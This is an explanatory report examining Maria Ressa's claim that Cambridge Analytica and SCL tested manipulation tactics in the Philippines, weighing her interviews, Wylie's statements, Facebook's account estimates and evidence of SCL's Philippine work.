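# Maria Ressa's claim that Cambridge Analytica used the Philippines as a testing ground

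## What does Maria Ressa claim about Cambridge Analytica and the Philippines?

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, argues that political consultants tested methods of social media manipulation on Filipinos before taking them to Western countries. She means Cambridge Analytica, the company at the centre of a 2018 scandal over Facebook data, and its British parent company, SCL Group. Her wording has changed over the years. The latest version is from her December 2026 testimony in The Hague at the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines.

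Ressa spent almost 20 years running CNN's bureaus in Manila and Jakarta, then headed news at ABS-CBN, the largest Philippine broadcaster. In 2012 she and a few colleagues started Rappler, an online news site, with a staff of 12. In Frontline's *Maria Ressa*, an interview for the American documentary series, she said that Facebook had supplied up to 75 percent of Rappler's traffic, and that almost 97 percent of Filipinos on the internet used Facebook.

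Filipinos elected Duterte president in May 2016. He had made his name as mayor of the southern city of Davao and had promised voters a violent campaign against drugs. The Philippine Truth Commission has documented 8,320 killings between 2016 and 2022, which it treats as a minimum, according to *Ressa* (Apacible, 2026). Rappler covered the killings and the online abuse of people who questioned them. In just over a year from January 2018, the government opened 11 cases and investigations against Ressa and her company.

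Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL) was a political consultancy that worked on elections in many countries. Cambridge Analytica was its offshoot for data-driven campaigning, active mainly in the United States. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee, revealed that the company had acquired the data of millions of Facebook users, which the academic Aleksandr Kogan had collected through a personality quiz. Facebook then estimated how many accounts the quiz might have reached in each country. Rappler reported that the Philippines ranked second, with about 1.2 million accounts, behind the United States with 70.6 million. Cambridge Analytica closed later that year. Much of what Ressa has since said about the company starts from the Philippines' second place in Facebook's estimate.

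### "Six months ahead"

Ressa gave the Frontline interview on 19 April 2018, two weeks after Facebook released its count. Cambridge Analytica does not appear in the published transcript, which Frontline edited for clarity and length. She describes a Philippine operation on an American platform. Duterte's campaign had a central team that sent out a message of the day. Four groups, three for the main regions of the country and one for Filipinos working abroad, adapted the message and spread it with the help of about 500 volunteer groups. Ressa expected this network to go quiet after the election, but in July 2016 it began attacking anyone who questioned the drug war.

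Rappler's staff began collecting data and identified 26 fake accounts that followed one another and, by a manual count, influenced almost 3 million others. At the end of August 2016, Ressa took the data to three Facebook employees in Singapore and reminded them that the United States had an election coming. She joked that Trump could win if they did nothing, and everybody laughed. She said that Facebook asked for the data again after Trump won.

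That is the background to her remark in the interview that the Philippines is "six months ahead of the United States", since Duterte's victory came six months before Trump's. She also called the country a "cautionary tale". Both phrases are about the order of events, which doesn't show that anyone used the Philippines as a testing ground, and Ressa did not say in this interview that anyone had.

Ressa's newsroom, Rappler, went a little further at about the same time. It reported on a talk that Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had given in Manila in 2015 about winning elections with data. The report said the company had used psychographic profiling techniques for Trump and "apparently in the Philippines" too. Such profiling predicts people's personality traits from data such as Facebook likes, so that a campaign can fit its messages to them. The only evidence Rappler gave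 for their use in the Philippines was Facebook's count of Filipino accounts. The inference is weak because the count is evidence about whether people's data was taken, not whether it was used to influence them.

### The Wylie interview

The testing-ground claim itself dates from September 2019, when Ressa interviewed Wylie at a festival in Sydney. Rappler published the full text of the interview, so readers can see who said what about which country.

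Ressa opened by asking Wylie what role the Philippines had played for his company. Wylie answered that SCL had "a relatively long history working in Filipino politics" from before his time there, and that staff kept visiting the country while he was at Cambridge Analytica. He said the company generally went into countries with weak regulation, made propaganda for politicians, and collected favours from them afterwards. He called the Philippines an "ideal target" because many Filipinos were online and used social media heavily.

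Ressa asked Wylie whether he meant a target "as in a place to experiment", and he said yes. This is the closest he came to stating her claim, though the word "experiment" was hers. He then returned to speaking generally, saying that it is harder to test ways to manipulate voters in the United States, Britain or Europe, where regulators and police are strong. He said that "countries in the global south", where the media may be unbalanced and corruption is common, offer "an ideal petri dish type situation". If a technique fails there, he said, nobody gets caught, and if it works, the company can "figure out how to port that into other countries". He added that SCL had worked in many places in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Caribbean to develop technologies before taking them to the West.

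Wylie said that the company experimented in poorer countries and exported the results, and he agreed that the Philippines was a place for experiments, but he gave no example of either. The interview contains no named technique that SCL tried on Filipinos, no date or result for a trial, and no later campaign that used the same technique.

Wylie's answers grew more cautious as Ressa's questions became more specific. When she asked about Istratehiya, a Philippine firm that she linked to SCL and to a Duterte supporter, he replied, "I didn't work in the Philippines," and said he did not want to speculate. He was aware of a Philippine office, which he believed had been listed on the company's website. When she asked whether Nix had worked for Duterte's campaign, he said he couldn't say for sure because he had not been one of the people who handled Southeast Asia. He said he did know that the company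 had worked in the country at that time, and he understood the work to be for "an alt-right candidate who used to be a mayor". The description fits Duterte, but Wylie did not name the candidate and added, "I can't confirm exactly".

Ressa also put the broadest version of the claim to Wylie, asking whether it was fair to say that "the petri dish in the Philippines" had paved the way for Brexit and Donald Trump. Wylie had used the petri dish image for a whole class of countries, not just the Philippines. He neither accepted nor rejected her version. He said that Philippine politics looked a lot like American politics, with "a president who was Trump before Trump was Trump", that people close to Duterte had relationships with SCL and Cambridge Analytica, and that more data had been collected in the Philippines than anywhere except the United States. He then turned to the company's use of local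 front firms and said nothing about Brexit. His points don't show whether the Philippines paved the way, because they fit equally well either way.

Wylie worked inside the company and heard first-hand how its people talked about their business. But what he said about the Philippines was second-hand, and he acknowledged that he had picked it up from colleagues.

### From the interview to the article

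Later that month, Ressa recounted the conversation in *Americans, look to the Philippines to see a dystopian future*, published in the Los Angeles Times. She writes that Wylie told her the company used the Philippines as a "petri dish" for testing behaviour modification tactics, including spreading propaganda and manipulating voters. She writes that he also said SCL and Cambridge Analytica could "port" to the West what they learned in the Philippines and other countries of the global south.

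What Wylie said partly supports the article. His "yes" supports part of the first sentence, and his remark about developing technologies before porting them supports part of the second. But Wylie described a type of country as a petri dish, and Ressa applies the term to the Philippines alone. She also presents his description of favourable conditions as a report of something that happened. The article leaves out his reservations, including that he, its only witness, had never worked in the Philippines and could not confirm whom the company had worked for.

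Rappler's own news story on the interview fairly attributes to Wylie the view that "countries like the Philippines" were perfect places for tests, and it includes his "I can't confirm exactly". But it leaves out his statement that he had not worked there. It also starts the petri dish quotation at "It creates", omitting the words about the global south just before it, so the sentence seems to be about the Philippines.

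A few days after the article appeared, Ressa retold the story in a keynote speech to investigative journalists in Hamburg. The Global Investigative Journalism Network, which organised the conference, covered the speech in *Maria Ressa on the Battle for Truth*. She introduced the petri dish line as "a direct quote" about the Philippines. She also quoted Wylie as speaking of porting techniques "to the West", while the transcript has "into other countries". This second change matters less because he mentioned the West a moment later. Ressa was more candid about Brexit and Trump than she had been in print. She told the audience that Wylie "side-stepped a little bit, uncomfortable", then read out his indirect answer at length.

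Rappler still used the short form of the claim when it introduced a later interview by Ressa with Brittany Kaiser, a former business development director at Cambridge Analytica. It said Wylie had called the Philippines *the* "petri dish" for data manipulation.

### The book and the trial

Ressa returned to the conversation in her 2022 memoir, *How to Stand Up to a Dictator*. Bleby (2023), in *Developing world is the lab where social media platforms test influence peddling*, quotes from it Wylie's remark that "you won't get caught". In the column's headline, the platforms do the testing, and Bleby's example of a method taken elsewhere is Stop the Steal, Trump's campaign to overturn the 2020 election, two years after Cambridge Analytica closed. By this stage, at least among Ressa's readers, the idea of a testing ground was no longer tied to the company. The Diplomat's *What is happening to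 us is coming for you* (2023), an article about Ressa's warnings, likewise traces the online campaign for the drug war to Duterte's administration, advertising agencies and political proxies.

Ressa made the claim in December 2026 as a prosecution witness in the International Criminal Court's case against Duterte. Prosecutors accuse him of three counts of crimes against humanity for murders and attempted murders between 2011 and 2019. *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies* (Cole, 2026) reports that he denies the charges. Ressa testified from 1 to 3 December and was the first of about 100 witnesses the prosecution expects to call, according to CNA's *'The horror'* (2026).

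Her testimony about social media dealt largely with the home-grown network she had described to Frontline. *Maria Ressa Testifies at ICC* (Apacible, 2026) gives the fullest account. Ressa told the judges that the online machinery of Duterte's 2016 campaign had manufactured the appearance of grassroots support, a practice known as astroturfing, and that his side used this "manufactured consent" against critics after the election. She argued that the drug war could not have reached the scale it did without these information operations. She named three Filipino social media personalities as key nodes in the network. One of them, Sass Rogando Sasot, wrote to the court the same day to call the testimony false and malicious, and denied ever working for Duterte's administration or taking its money. Apacible's report does not mention Cambridge Analytica.

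*Duterte Trial* (Cuda, 2026), an article by another reporter for the British newspaper Byline Times, opens with a sentence in quotation marks, "Cambridge Analytica used the Philippines as a testing ground for tactics of mass manipulation." The line beneath attributes it to Ressa as a witness for the prosecution. *'Cambridge Analytica in the Philippines'* (Cuda, 2026), a newsletter from the same day, says that Ressa "told the Court" about the testing ground. An earlier piece, *Journalist v 'Dictator'* (Cuda, 2026), has the same kind of attribution under a different quotation, which Cuda introduces as spoken in court.

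Ressa therefore very probably said "testing ground" herself, and very probably on the stand, but both attributions come from one reporter. The official transcript would show her exact words, the question she was answering, and whether she gave the judges any basis for the claim. If the quotation is accurate, it is the most definite version of the claim, because she asserts the testing as fact, whereas in 2019 she presented the petri dish as something Wylie had told her.

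Duterte's lawyers concentrated on the killings. Peter Haynes, the lead defence counsel, asked Ressa what distinguished drug war deaths from killings by gangs or vigilantes, Apacible reported. Ressa acknowledged that she had not witnessed the killings or visited the crime scenes, and that she relied on sources and other journalists' reports. She maintained that a policy had created a system of impunity: "President Duterte said it repeatedly. He gave orders." None of the exchanges in Apacible's report mentions Cambridge Analytica. The defence had little reason to raise it, because the charges are about murder and the judges can reach a verdict without deciding what the company did with Facebook data. The trial is therefore unlikely to test Ressa's claim about the company. Haynes's point about second-hand knowledge would also apply to that claim, since what Ressa has said publicly about SCL's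 experiments comes from Wylie, who had not seen them either.

### What she uses the case to argue

Ressa tells the story mainly as a warning. "If you're American, look to us to see a dystopian future," she wrote in the Los Angeles Times, where she listed the elections in order: Duterte in May 2016, the Brexit vote a month later, then Trump, then Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil. She told an audience in Hamburg that what was happening in the Philippines was "coming soon to a democracy near you". The warning does not depend on Cambridge Analytica, because other democracies could learn from the Philippine experience even if nobody had planned it as a trial.

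Ressa also blames the platforms. In the Frontline interview she compared Facebook to a builder who puts up a city without traffic lights and lets the cars crash. She wanted the company to remove fake accounts, enforce rules against hate and change the algorithms that reward anger, and to leave countries like hers if it would not act. She thought media literacy programmes handed users a problem that Facebook had made. She based this argument on Rappler's own data and did not mention Cambridge Analytica. Her later claims about Cambridge Analytica added a foreign villain and a link to voters in the West. In Hamburg she went on to ask for a global database of disinformation networks and a kind of international police force to pursue them.

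Ressa also mentioned artificial intelligence in her Hamburg speech, while discussing advertising. She said the platforms' business model sucks people's experiences into a database, "organized by artificial intelligence, then sold to the highest bidder". In the same speech she named Cambridge Analytica when citing Wylie's answer about Trump. She described AI as one component of targeted advertising and, in GIJN's account, did not propose rules for AI itself. She addressed her demands to the technology companies, which she thought were the only ones able to do something meaningful in the short term.

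### Four claims in one

The phrase "testing ground" combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Any of the first three could be true even if the next one is false.

1. **Filipino data was taken.** Somebody obtained information from the Facebook accounts of people in the Philippines, and Cambridge Analytica received it. Ressa relies on Facebook's count for this.
2. **SCL worked in the country.** The company, or a local partner acting for it, carried out political work for a Philippine client. Wylie says it did, from what he knew as an employee elsewhere in the firm. Contracts, payments or the word of a client would be stronger evidence.
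3. **Methods were tested there.** This asks for more than a campaign. SCL must have tried a technique on Filipinos to find out whether it worked, and learned something from the result. Ressa's support is Wylie's "yes", together with his general account of the global south.
4. **Those methods were carried to the West.** A technique tried in the Philippines must have gone into a later campaign in a country such as the United States or Britain. It is not enough that similar things happened there afterwards. When Ressa asked Wylie about this directly, he talked about something else.

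## What does the figure of 1.18 million Filipino Facebook accounts show?

Facebook estimated that Kogan's app could have reached at most 1.18 million accounts in the Philippines. The figure does not show how many Filipinos' data Cambridge Analytica held. SCL paid Kogan for data about Americans, and investigators who searched the company's computers concluded that this is what it received.

### How the app took data

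Until 2015, Facebook let outside developers collect information about people who had never used their apps. When a user logged in to an app through Facebook and agreed to share data, the app could request the profiles of that user and their friends, and nobody had to ask the friends. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Kogan told British members of parliament that an app could take what the user could see on a friend's profile, provided the friend's privacy settings allowed it.

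Kogan, then a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built his app in 2013 and twice changed its name and purpose. By his account in Kogan (2018), *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, 5,000 to 15,000 people used it at first for his laboratory's academic studies. In the summer of 2014 he adapted it for a project with SCL, which he ran through a new company, Global Science Research (GSR). Late that year he turned it into a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife", which only a few hundred people took. Kogan says that SCL received data only from the summer 2014 version, which GSR had attached to a paid survey, and not from the later quiz, whose name the scandal made famous.

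The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, set out the details of the SCL project in a ruling against Cambridge Analytica. The company was bankrupt by then and did not contest the facts. As described by Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, the project worked like this:

1. Qualtrics, a survey company in Utah, recruited people in the United States and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions, including some about politics.
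2. The survey asked them to log in to Facebook through the app. Half refused at first, so Kogan and his clients added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifiable information. It collected their Facebook user IDs anyway.
3. The app took each person's gender, birth date, city, list of friends and "likes" of public pages. It took much the same details about the friends, along with their names.
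4. Kogan used the survey answers and likes to train a model that could predict personality traits from likes alone. He could then score the friends, who had answered no questions.
5. GSR matched the scores to American voter records supplied by SCL, and sent the matched records back.

Phillips writes that the project would have had little value to SCL if the scores could not be matched with US voters. A score for someone in Manila would have had no matching voter record.

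### How Facebook arrived at 87 million

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated SCL and Cambridge Analytica. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) said about 300,000 people worldwide had used the app. On 4 April 2018, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer, wrote in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* that Cambridge Analytica might have improperly received data on as many as 87 million people, "mostly in the US". Facebook's figure is much larger because it includes the app users' friends.

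GMA News' *PHL had 2nd most number of accounts accessed by Cambridge Analytica* quotes the caveat Facebook published with its chart of the worst-affected countries. Facebook said it did not know exactly what the app had shared or how many people were affected, and that it had used "as expansive a methodology as possible" to estimate the maximum number of accounts.

Facebook explained the method in a statement to Quartz about its Indian users. It counted everyone who had installed the app and every account that had been friends with one of them at any time between November 2013, when the app went live, and May 2015, when Facebook cut off the app's access to friends' data. It also included people who might have blocked such sharing, because it had limited records of when they had changed their settings.

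This method was bound to produce a high number. It covers any friendship with an installer during those 18 months, including friendships that began after the installer had finished the survey. The period also starts about seven months before GSR signed its contract with SCL in June 2014, so the count appears to include friends of people who had used only the academic version. An affected account is therefore one that the app may have reached, whatever Kogan was using it for at the time.

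Newsbytes.PH's *PH 2nd most affected country by Cambridge Analytica data mining scandal* lists the United States first with 70,632,350 affected accounts, followed by the Philippines with 1,175,870, Indonesia with 1,096,666 and the United Kingdom with 1,079,031. The Philippines had about 1.4 percent of the 87 million accounts, and the United States had 81 percent. The Philippines did come second, as Ressa and Wylie have both pointed out, but it was only about 79,000 accounts ahead of Indonesia and, like Indonesia and the United Kingdom, far behind the United States.

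After a first look at Facebook's documents, the head of the National Privacy Commission (NPC), the Philippine data protection regulator, thought the true figure was probably lower than 1.18 million. GMA News' *Cambridge Analytica accessed fewer than 1.1M Pinoy accounts* reported that Facebook had based its estimate on "locations" and had only assumed the accounts belonged to Filipinos.

### Where the Filipino accounts came from

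Only 558 people in the Philippines installed the app, according to *Press Statement from Privacy Commissioner Raymund Enriquez Liboro on the Facebook Controversy* (Liboro, 2018), which cites Facebook for the number. "From this," Liboro wrote, 1,175,312 more Filipinos may have been affected through sharing. His wording suggests that the 558 installers exposed all the others. To do so, they would have needed an average of about 2,106 friends each, with no friends in common. Kogan told the British committee that the average was closer to 200 to 300.

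Other countries' figures are even stranger. The figures below for Australia and New Zealand come from Gizmodo's *Just 53 People Used the App That Let Cambridge Analytica Swipe Data*.

| | People who installed the app | Other accounts counted | Others per installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 10 | 63,714 | 6,371 |
| Australia | 53 | about 311,070 | about 5,870 |
| Philippines | 558 | 1,175,312 | 2,106 |
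| India | 335 | 562,120 | 1,678 |
| Worldwide | about 300,000 | up to 86.7 million | about 290 |

Ten New Zealanders are very unlikely to have had more than 6,000 friends each. But the worldwide average is about 290 per installer, which is within Kogan's range. The national ratios are so high because Facebook grouped affected accounts by where their owners appeared to be, rather than where the friend who installed the app was. If a woman in California took the survey and was Facebook friends with a cousin in Manila, Facebook counted her in the American total and her cousin in the Philippine one. Dividing the Philippine total by the number of Philippine installers therefore compares two groups with little connection.

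Facebook probably counted most of the 1.18 million Filipinos because a friend abroad had installed the app. If the 558 installers in the Philippines had 300 friends each, with no overlap, they would account for roughly 167,000 people, or 14 percent of the total. Filipinos may well have had more friends than the average user, but even at 1,000 each, the local installers would account for less than half. Most of the rest were probably friends of Americans, since GSR's survey recruited in the United States and nearly all installers were there.

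A likely reason the Philippines ranked so high is that Filipinos had large networks of friends and many relatives in the United States. The number of Facebook users cannot be the whole explanation. India had the most users, over 241 million, but came seventh. Indonesia had more than 115 million, and just under 1 percent of them were affected. *Privacy body probes Facebook data breach, demands full disclosure* (Espina-Varona, 2018) puts the number of Philippine accounts at 67 million, which makes the country's share about 1.8 percent. The role of friends and relatives is an inference, because Facebook did not publish how many affected Filipinos had an American friend who installed the app. Facebook could probably test it, since Kogan told the committee that the company had once given him monthly counts of new friendships between every pair of countries.

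If SCL had been using the app to study Filipinos, it would probably have recruited survey-takers in the Philippines. The 558 people who installed it there were less than 0.2 percent of the worldwide total. That is not evidence of a Philippine project, and the country could have ranked second without one.

### Did the data reach Cambridge Analytica?

Kogan's app may well have collected data on a large number of Filipinos. What happened to that data depends on what SCL had ordered. A June 2014 contract covered people in 11 US states, and a second agreement in January 2015 added the other 39. When the British committee asked Kogan which country the data was for, he said "we were collecting data for the United States". In Kogan (2018), *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, he told the US Senate that GSR had transferred about 30 million personality profiles to SCL, with some demographic data and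 likes.

Kogan had reasons to play down the affair, since Facebook had accused him of lying to it and he thought he was being made a scapegoat. But he admitted giving SCL data on tens of millions of Americans, which Alexander Nix had denied to the same committee. He probably had little to gain from admitting that while hiding a smaller transfer of Filipino data. His written evidence also covers Eunoia, a company that Wylie set up after leaving SCL. GSR gave Eunoia a fuller copy of the data than SCL got, but it was also limited to people who gave their location as the United States. Some data from outside the country may have gone to Kogan's university laboratory, because GSR gave it an anonymised copy of what the app had collected.

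The ICO checked much of this against SCL's own files. Its investigators reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. They used emails, contracts, invoices, datasets and code to reconstruct how the company had obtained and used personal data, and compared the results with witness interviews. They concluded that the data Kogan shared with SCL eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters. The first four batches, in autumn 2014, covered 2.1 million. The ICO relied on this finding when it ruled out the use of GSR's data in the Brexit referendum.

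The investigators found evidence that in September 2015 SCL held data including Facebook likes for 30 million people, which matches the transfer of American data. But that figure is so round that it could include a million Filipinos. The contracts and the matching of profiles to American voter records are better evidence that SCL received no Philippine data from Kogan, though there could be a few exceptions, such as registered US voters whom Facebook counted as being in the Philippines.

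The ICO's evidence had gaps. Several of the devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. SCL's staff had searched for Kogan's data and deleted it in early 2016, then deleted more in April 2017, including a database named "kogan_import". The ICO had no full list of SCL's datasets and could not always tell where the data it found had come from. It concentrated on political uses of Kogan's and GSR's data, and did not investigate SCL's campaigns in the Philippines. Its finding is strong evidence about the Facebook data Kogan supplied, but no evidence either way on whether SCL collected information about Filipinos by other means, such as polling or a local partner.

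Facebook reached a similar conclusion about European Union countries within months of publishing its chart. In June 2018 Stephen Satterfield, one of its privacy policy directors, told EU lawmakers that the best available information suggested Kogan had shared no European users' data with Cambridge Analytica. His colleague Richard Allan said that Kogan might have collected such data, but had delivered the Americans' data "because that's all they wanted". According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Says EU Data Unlikely Shared With Cambridge Analytica*, Facebook based this conclusion on Kogan's testimony, his contracts and its own analysis, and said it could not be sure until it had completed an audit.

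The lawmakers had earlier heard that up to 2.7 million Europeans might be affected, and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer group BEUC said the new statement contradicted that figure. Strictly, the two were compatible, because the 2.7 million was a maximum for how many people's data might have been shared, while Satterfield was describing what Kogan had probably handed over. But Facebook had caused the confusion by presenting everyone the app might have reached as people whose data may have gone to Cambridge Analytica.

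Facebook gave Indonesia, just below the Philippines in the ranking, a similar assurance in July. Free Malaysia Today's *Facebook says Indonesian user data not misused* (2018) quotes the company as saying that the evidence "strongly" indicated Kogan had not given data on Facebook users in Indonesia to Cambridge Analytica or SCL. An Indonesian official went further than Facebook and said that nobody had collected Indonesians' data at all.

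Facebook does not appear to have made a public statement of this kind about Filipinos as a group. The same reasoning would apply to them, since Kogan's contracts did not cover the Philippines, just as they did not cover Indonesia or Europe. The closest thing to such a statement is a letter about one Filipino user, which Facebook wrote in reply to the NPC.

### The Philippine inquiry

The NPC met Facebook's representatives on 27 March 2018, about ten days after the scandal broke, and opened a formal inquiry in April. Rappler reported that the inquiry was meant to determine whether anyone had processed Filipinos' personal data without authorisation or otherwise broken the country's Data Privacy Act of 2012. The commission gave Facebook 15 days to reply. Liboro complained that the company's earlier answers had been "generic and inadequate". Espina-Varona reported that the NPC demanded documents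 including records of the information that had passed from Facebook to Kogan and from Kogan to Cambridge Analytica. Those records could have shown whether any Filipino data had reached Cambridge Analytica.

The commission expected to decide the case by the end of September, according to IAPP's *NPC to decide Facebook Cambridge Analytica case by end of Q3*. In late December, Philstar (2018) reported that the investigation was ongoing. The NPC does not appear to have published any findings from it since.

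The National Privacy Commission (NPC) did decide an individual complaint. Noemi Lardizabal-Dado, a Filipino writer whose account was among the 1.18 million, filed a case against Facebook on 16 April 2018. She describes the case in *Privacy body's decision on Dado v Facebook Inc on Cambridge Analytica issue*. She went to a hearing that August, but Facebook's representatives did not come and the hearing did not take place. The NPC's decision recorded her as the absent party, which she disputes. She wrote to the commission in 2020 and got no answer.

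In March 2021 the NPC ordered Facebook to respond to the complaint. In its reply, dated 1 May, the company confirmed that Dado was in the group it had published a count of three years earlier, whose data had "potentially" been shared with Kogan. It said there was no reason to believe that Cambridge Analytica had received her data. It could not say for certain that Kogan had received it, or identify the friend through whom he might have got it.

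The NPC dismissed the complaint on 6 December 2022 because Dado had not produced evidence for her allegations, but it left her free to file again. The dismissal was not a finding that her data was safe. She could not trace the data herself, because the records that might have shown where it went were with Facebook, Kogan and SCL. The NPC has not said publicly whether Facebook ever handed over the records it demanded in April 2018.

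## What work did SCL do in the Philippines?

No contract, invoice or named client has surfaced to show that SCL did paid political work in the Philippines. SCL twice advertised such work without naming the client, and two former employees have described other work of this kind. The best-documented contact is Alexander Nix's visit in May 2015, when he gave a talk in Manila and had lunch with men who later worked for Duterte.

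| Date | Claim | Evidence for it | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 or earlier | SCL ran a winning presidential campaign | SCL's website | Benigno Aquino's campaign manager |
| About 2013 or earlier | SCL rebranded an unnamed politician as tough on crime | SCL's brochure and website | A spokesman for Mar Roxas, one of the suggested clients |
| From about 2013 | The Manila firm Istratehiya was SCL's local office | SCL's brochure and website | Istratehiya |
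| May 2015 | Nix met future members of Duterte's campaign | Photographs and a newspaper report | Nobody, but they deny working with him |
| Before the 2016 election | Nix formed a partnership with a leading Philippine consultancy | Brittany Kaiser's account | Istratehiya, if she meant that firm |
| Not stated | Ferdinand Marcos Jr. asked for a "family rebranding" | Kaiser's account | Marcos |

### The presidential campaign

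In September 2010 the Internet Archive saved a copy of SCL's website that included a list of past successes. Gutierrez quotes the Philippine entry in *Cambridge Analytica’s parent firm claims it won 2010 election for PH president*. SCL wrote that a presidential candidate had asked it to run the whole campaign, that the work took seven months, and that it "successfully won the election for their candidate". The entry didn't name the candidate or give the year of the election, but the photograph beside it showed Filipinos queuing to vote. Rappler traced the photograph to 10 May 2010, the day Benigno Aquino III won the presidency.

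Butch Abad, who had managed Aquino's campaign, said in 2018 that he had never met anyone from SCL or heard of it working with the campaign. He thought the claim might be "a total fabrication", though he said he had "no idea" whether somebody else in the campaign had used the company. Aquino's supporters had split into two factions over who should be vice-president, so one could conceivably have hired a consultant without telling the other. SCL's version would still be implausible because, as Abad pointed out, a company that was managing everything would have been hard to overlook.

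The South China Morning Post's *the connections between Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte and Cambridge Analytica* suggests another possible client, Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, who narrowly won the 2004 election. SCL's list went back to 1999, and Arroyo needed help more than Aquino, who had 44 percent support in the polls by December 2009. This is a guess based on motive. The photograph points to 2010, although SCL could have used a recent picture to illustrate older work.

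The newspaper also reported a columnist's story that Aquino's cousin, Rapa Lopa, had hired SCL and asked Yolanda Ong, of the agency Campaigns and Grey, to carry out SCL's advice. Lopa and Ong denied this, and the columnist could not name his sources. The columnist also said Aquino did not take the advice, so even if his story is true, SCL did not run the campaign.

### The "man of action"

SCL gave a different account in a brochure from about 2013, which Quartz obtained. The client was an "incumbent" facing national elections, and his campaign team thought voters would reward his reputation for being kind and honourable. SCL's research suggested that many of them cared more about toughness, so it used crime to present him as a "strong, no-nonsense man of action". SCL gave no name or date, and did not say whether he won.

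It is unclear whether this is the campaign SCL had advertised in 2010. The client had a team with its own ideas about strategy, which doesn't fit well with SCL managing everything, and the word "man" rules out Arroyo as the client. The method SCL described is ordinary campaign research, in which a consultant asks voters what they want and adjusts the candidate's image. It did not involve Facebook data, since the brochure predates SCL's contract with Kogan's company.

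Quartz asked analysts of Philippine politics who the client might have been. They proposed three men:

- **Mar Roxas** ran for vice-president in 2010 and then joined Aquino's cabinet. Two anonymous analysts suggested him. One said he had begun to present himself as decisive in mid-2013, and pointed to his part in the response to fighting in Zamboanga that September and to Typhoon Haiyan in November. Those dates are awkwardly late for a brochure from about 2013, and his next election was in 2016. Nico Ravanilla, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was sceptical, because Roxas had campaigned as "Mr. Palengke", or Mr Market.
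- **Alan Peter Cayetano** could pass for a man of action on his 2013 platform, Ravanilla said, but did not campaign strongly on crime until he teamed up with Duterte. Another analyst said Cayetano was known to want foreign consultants.
- **Richard Gordon** ran for president in 2010 and for the Senate in 2013, when some of his advertisements called him "Action Gordon". One analyst doubted that he could have afforded SCL. Rappler, citing The New Yorker, put the company's price at between $200,000 and $2 million a campaign.

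None of the analysts offered direct knowledge of a contract. They were matching a few sentences of advertising to politicians' public images, and the sentences are vague enough to fit several politicians. Roxas's spokesman later denied that his camp had used SCL.

In April 2018, Robles reported in *How Cambridge Analytica’s parent company helped ‘man of action’ Rodrigo Duterte win* that SCL had boasted on its website of helping to elect Duterte in 2016. She had found a slightly longer version of the brochure's text on an archived page. It did not name Duterte, but she wrote that it "pointed clearly" to him.

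The resemblance was real. Duterte was known as a crime fighter, but in 2015 he first presented himself as a champion of federalism and economic prosperity. His social media director, Jose Gabriel "Pompee" La Viña, said after the election that the campaign had made drugs and crime a hot-button issue when most Filipinos had not considered it urgent.

However, the South China Morning Post had misread the date of the page. Two arrows at the top of the archived copy seemed to show a period from 2014 to 2015, which the newspaper took to include the run-up to the 2016 election. It later corrected the date to 31 December 2014, more than 16 months before Filipinos voted, and the brochure is even older. SCL was describing finished work, so it could not have meant the 2016 campaign, which had not yet begun.

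The details don't fit Duterte either. Rappler noted that he did not run for national office until 2016, and Quartz noted that he was well known for being tough on crime long before then. SCL might have helped him in some other way, but this text is not evidence that it did.

Other outlets had already picked up the original report. VICE's *Cambridge Analytica’s tools turned “kind” Duterte into a “no-nonsense” strongman* repeated it as fact. Before the correction, Christian Monsod, a former chairman of the Philippine elections commission, told Robles there were sufficient grounds for a preliminary investigation of SCL. The commission does not appear to have published any findings about the company.

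### Nix in Manila

Nix spoke at the National Press Club in Manila on 14 May 2015, a year before the election. Egco (2015), the club's president, covered the talk for the Manila Times. According to Egco's report, which Rappler quotes, Nix had come for "a research". He recommended psychographic profiling and other new methods, and said the most powerful way to win was "to have the people themselves campaign for you". He also claimed a "100 percent success rate" in more than 100 elections.

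Afterwards Nix had lunch at the club with Egco, Pompee La Viña, La Viña's cousin Peter Tiu Laviña, and Rey Faizal "Taipan" Millan, a lawyer from Duterte's home city of Davao. Peter Laviña posted photographs on Facebook. The South China Morning Post's *Cambridge Analytica boss Alexander Nix dined with two of Rodrigo Duterte’s campaign* reports that six months later both cousins were among those who persuaded Duterte to run. Pompee La Viña became Duterte's social media director and Peter Laviña his spokesman.

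La Viña's account is the most informative because he told Rappler, "I think the short talk of Nix influenced my work." He took from the talk the idea that emotions decide elections, and said the influence was obvious in the strategy he sent to Duterte's camp a month later. He denied learning psychographics from Nix, and said he had been "barely experimenting" with it. He also denied working with SCL, saying "we couldn't afford a consultant like him."

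This would mean that Nix influenced Duterte's campaign, but not that SCL was its consultant. Nix's remark about getting people to campaign for you fits the volunteer network Ressa has described, but campaigns recruited volunteers long before SCL existed. La Viña's own example was the role of emotion, which he could have learned about from many people.

When asked repeatedly whether the campaign had ties to SCL, he first said there were none as far as he knew, and later said he did not know. When asked if he knew of any foreign consultants, he replied, "If I were aware I wouldn't tell you," and mentioned friendships. He may have been protecting something, but his reply isn't an admission.

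Accounts also differ on how open the event was. In *Duterte supporters deny Cambridge Analytica links after photo surfaces* (Placido, 2018), La Viña calls it a public gathering covered by television news and says that Nix sat down with his group. La Viña told Rappler that the organisers were presenting Nix to the media in the hope of finding him clients. Malou Tiquia, who handled the campaign of Duterte's rival Jejomar Binay, said she received no invitation. The camps of two other candidates, Roxas and Grace Poe, said they had not dealt with SCL. The known contacts are therefore mainly with Duterte's side, but they are known because one of his supporters posted the pictures online.

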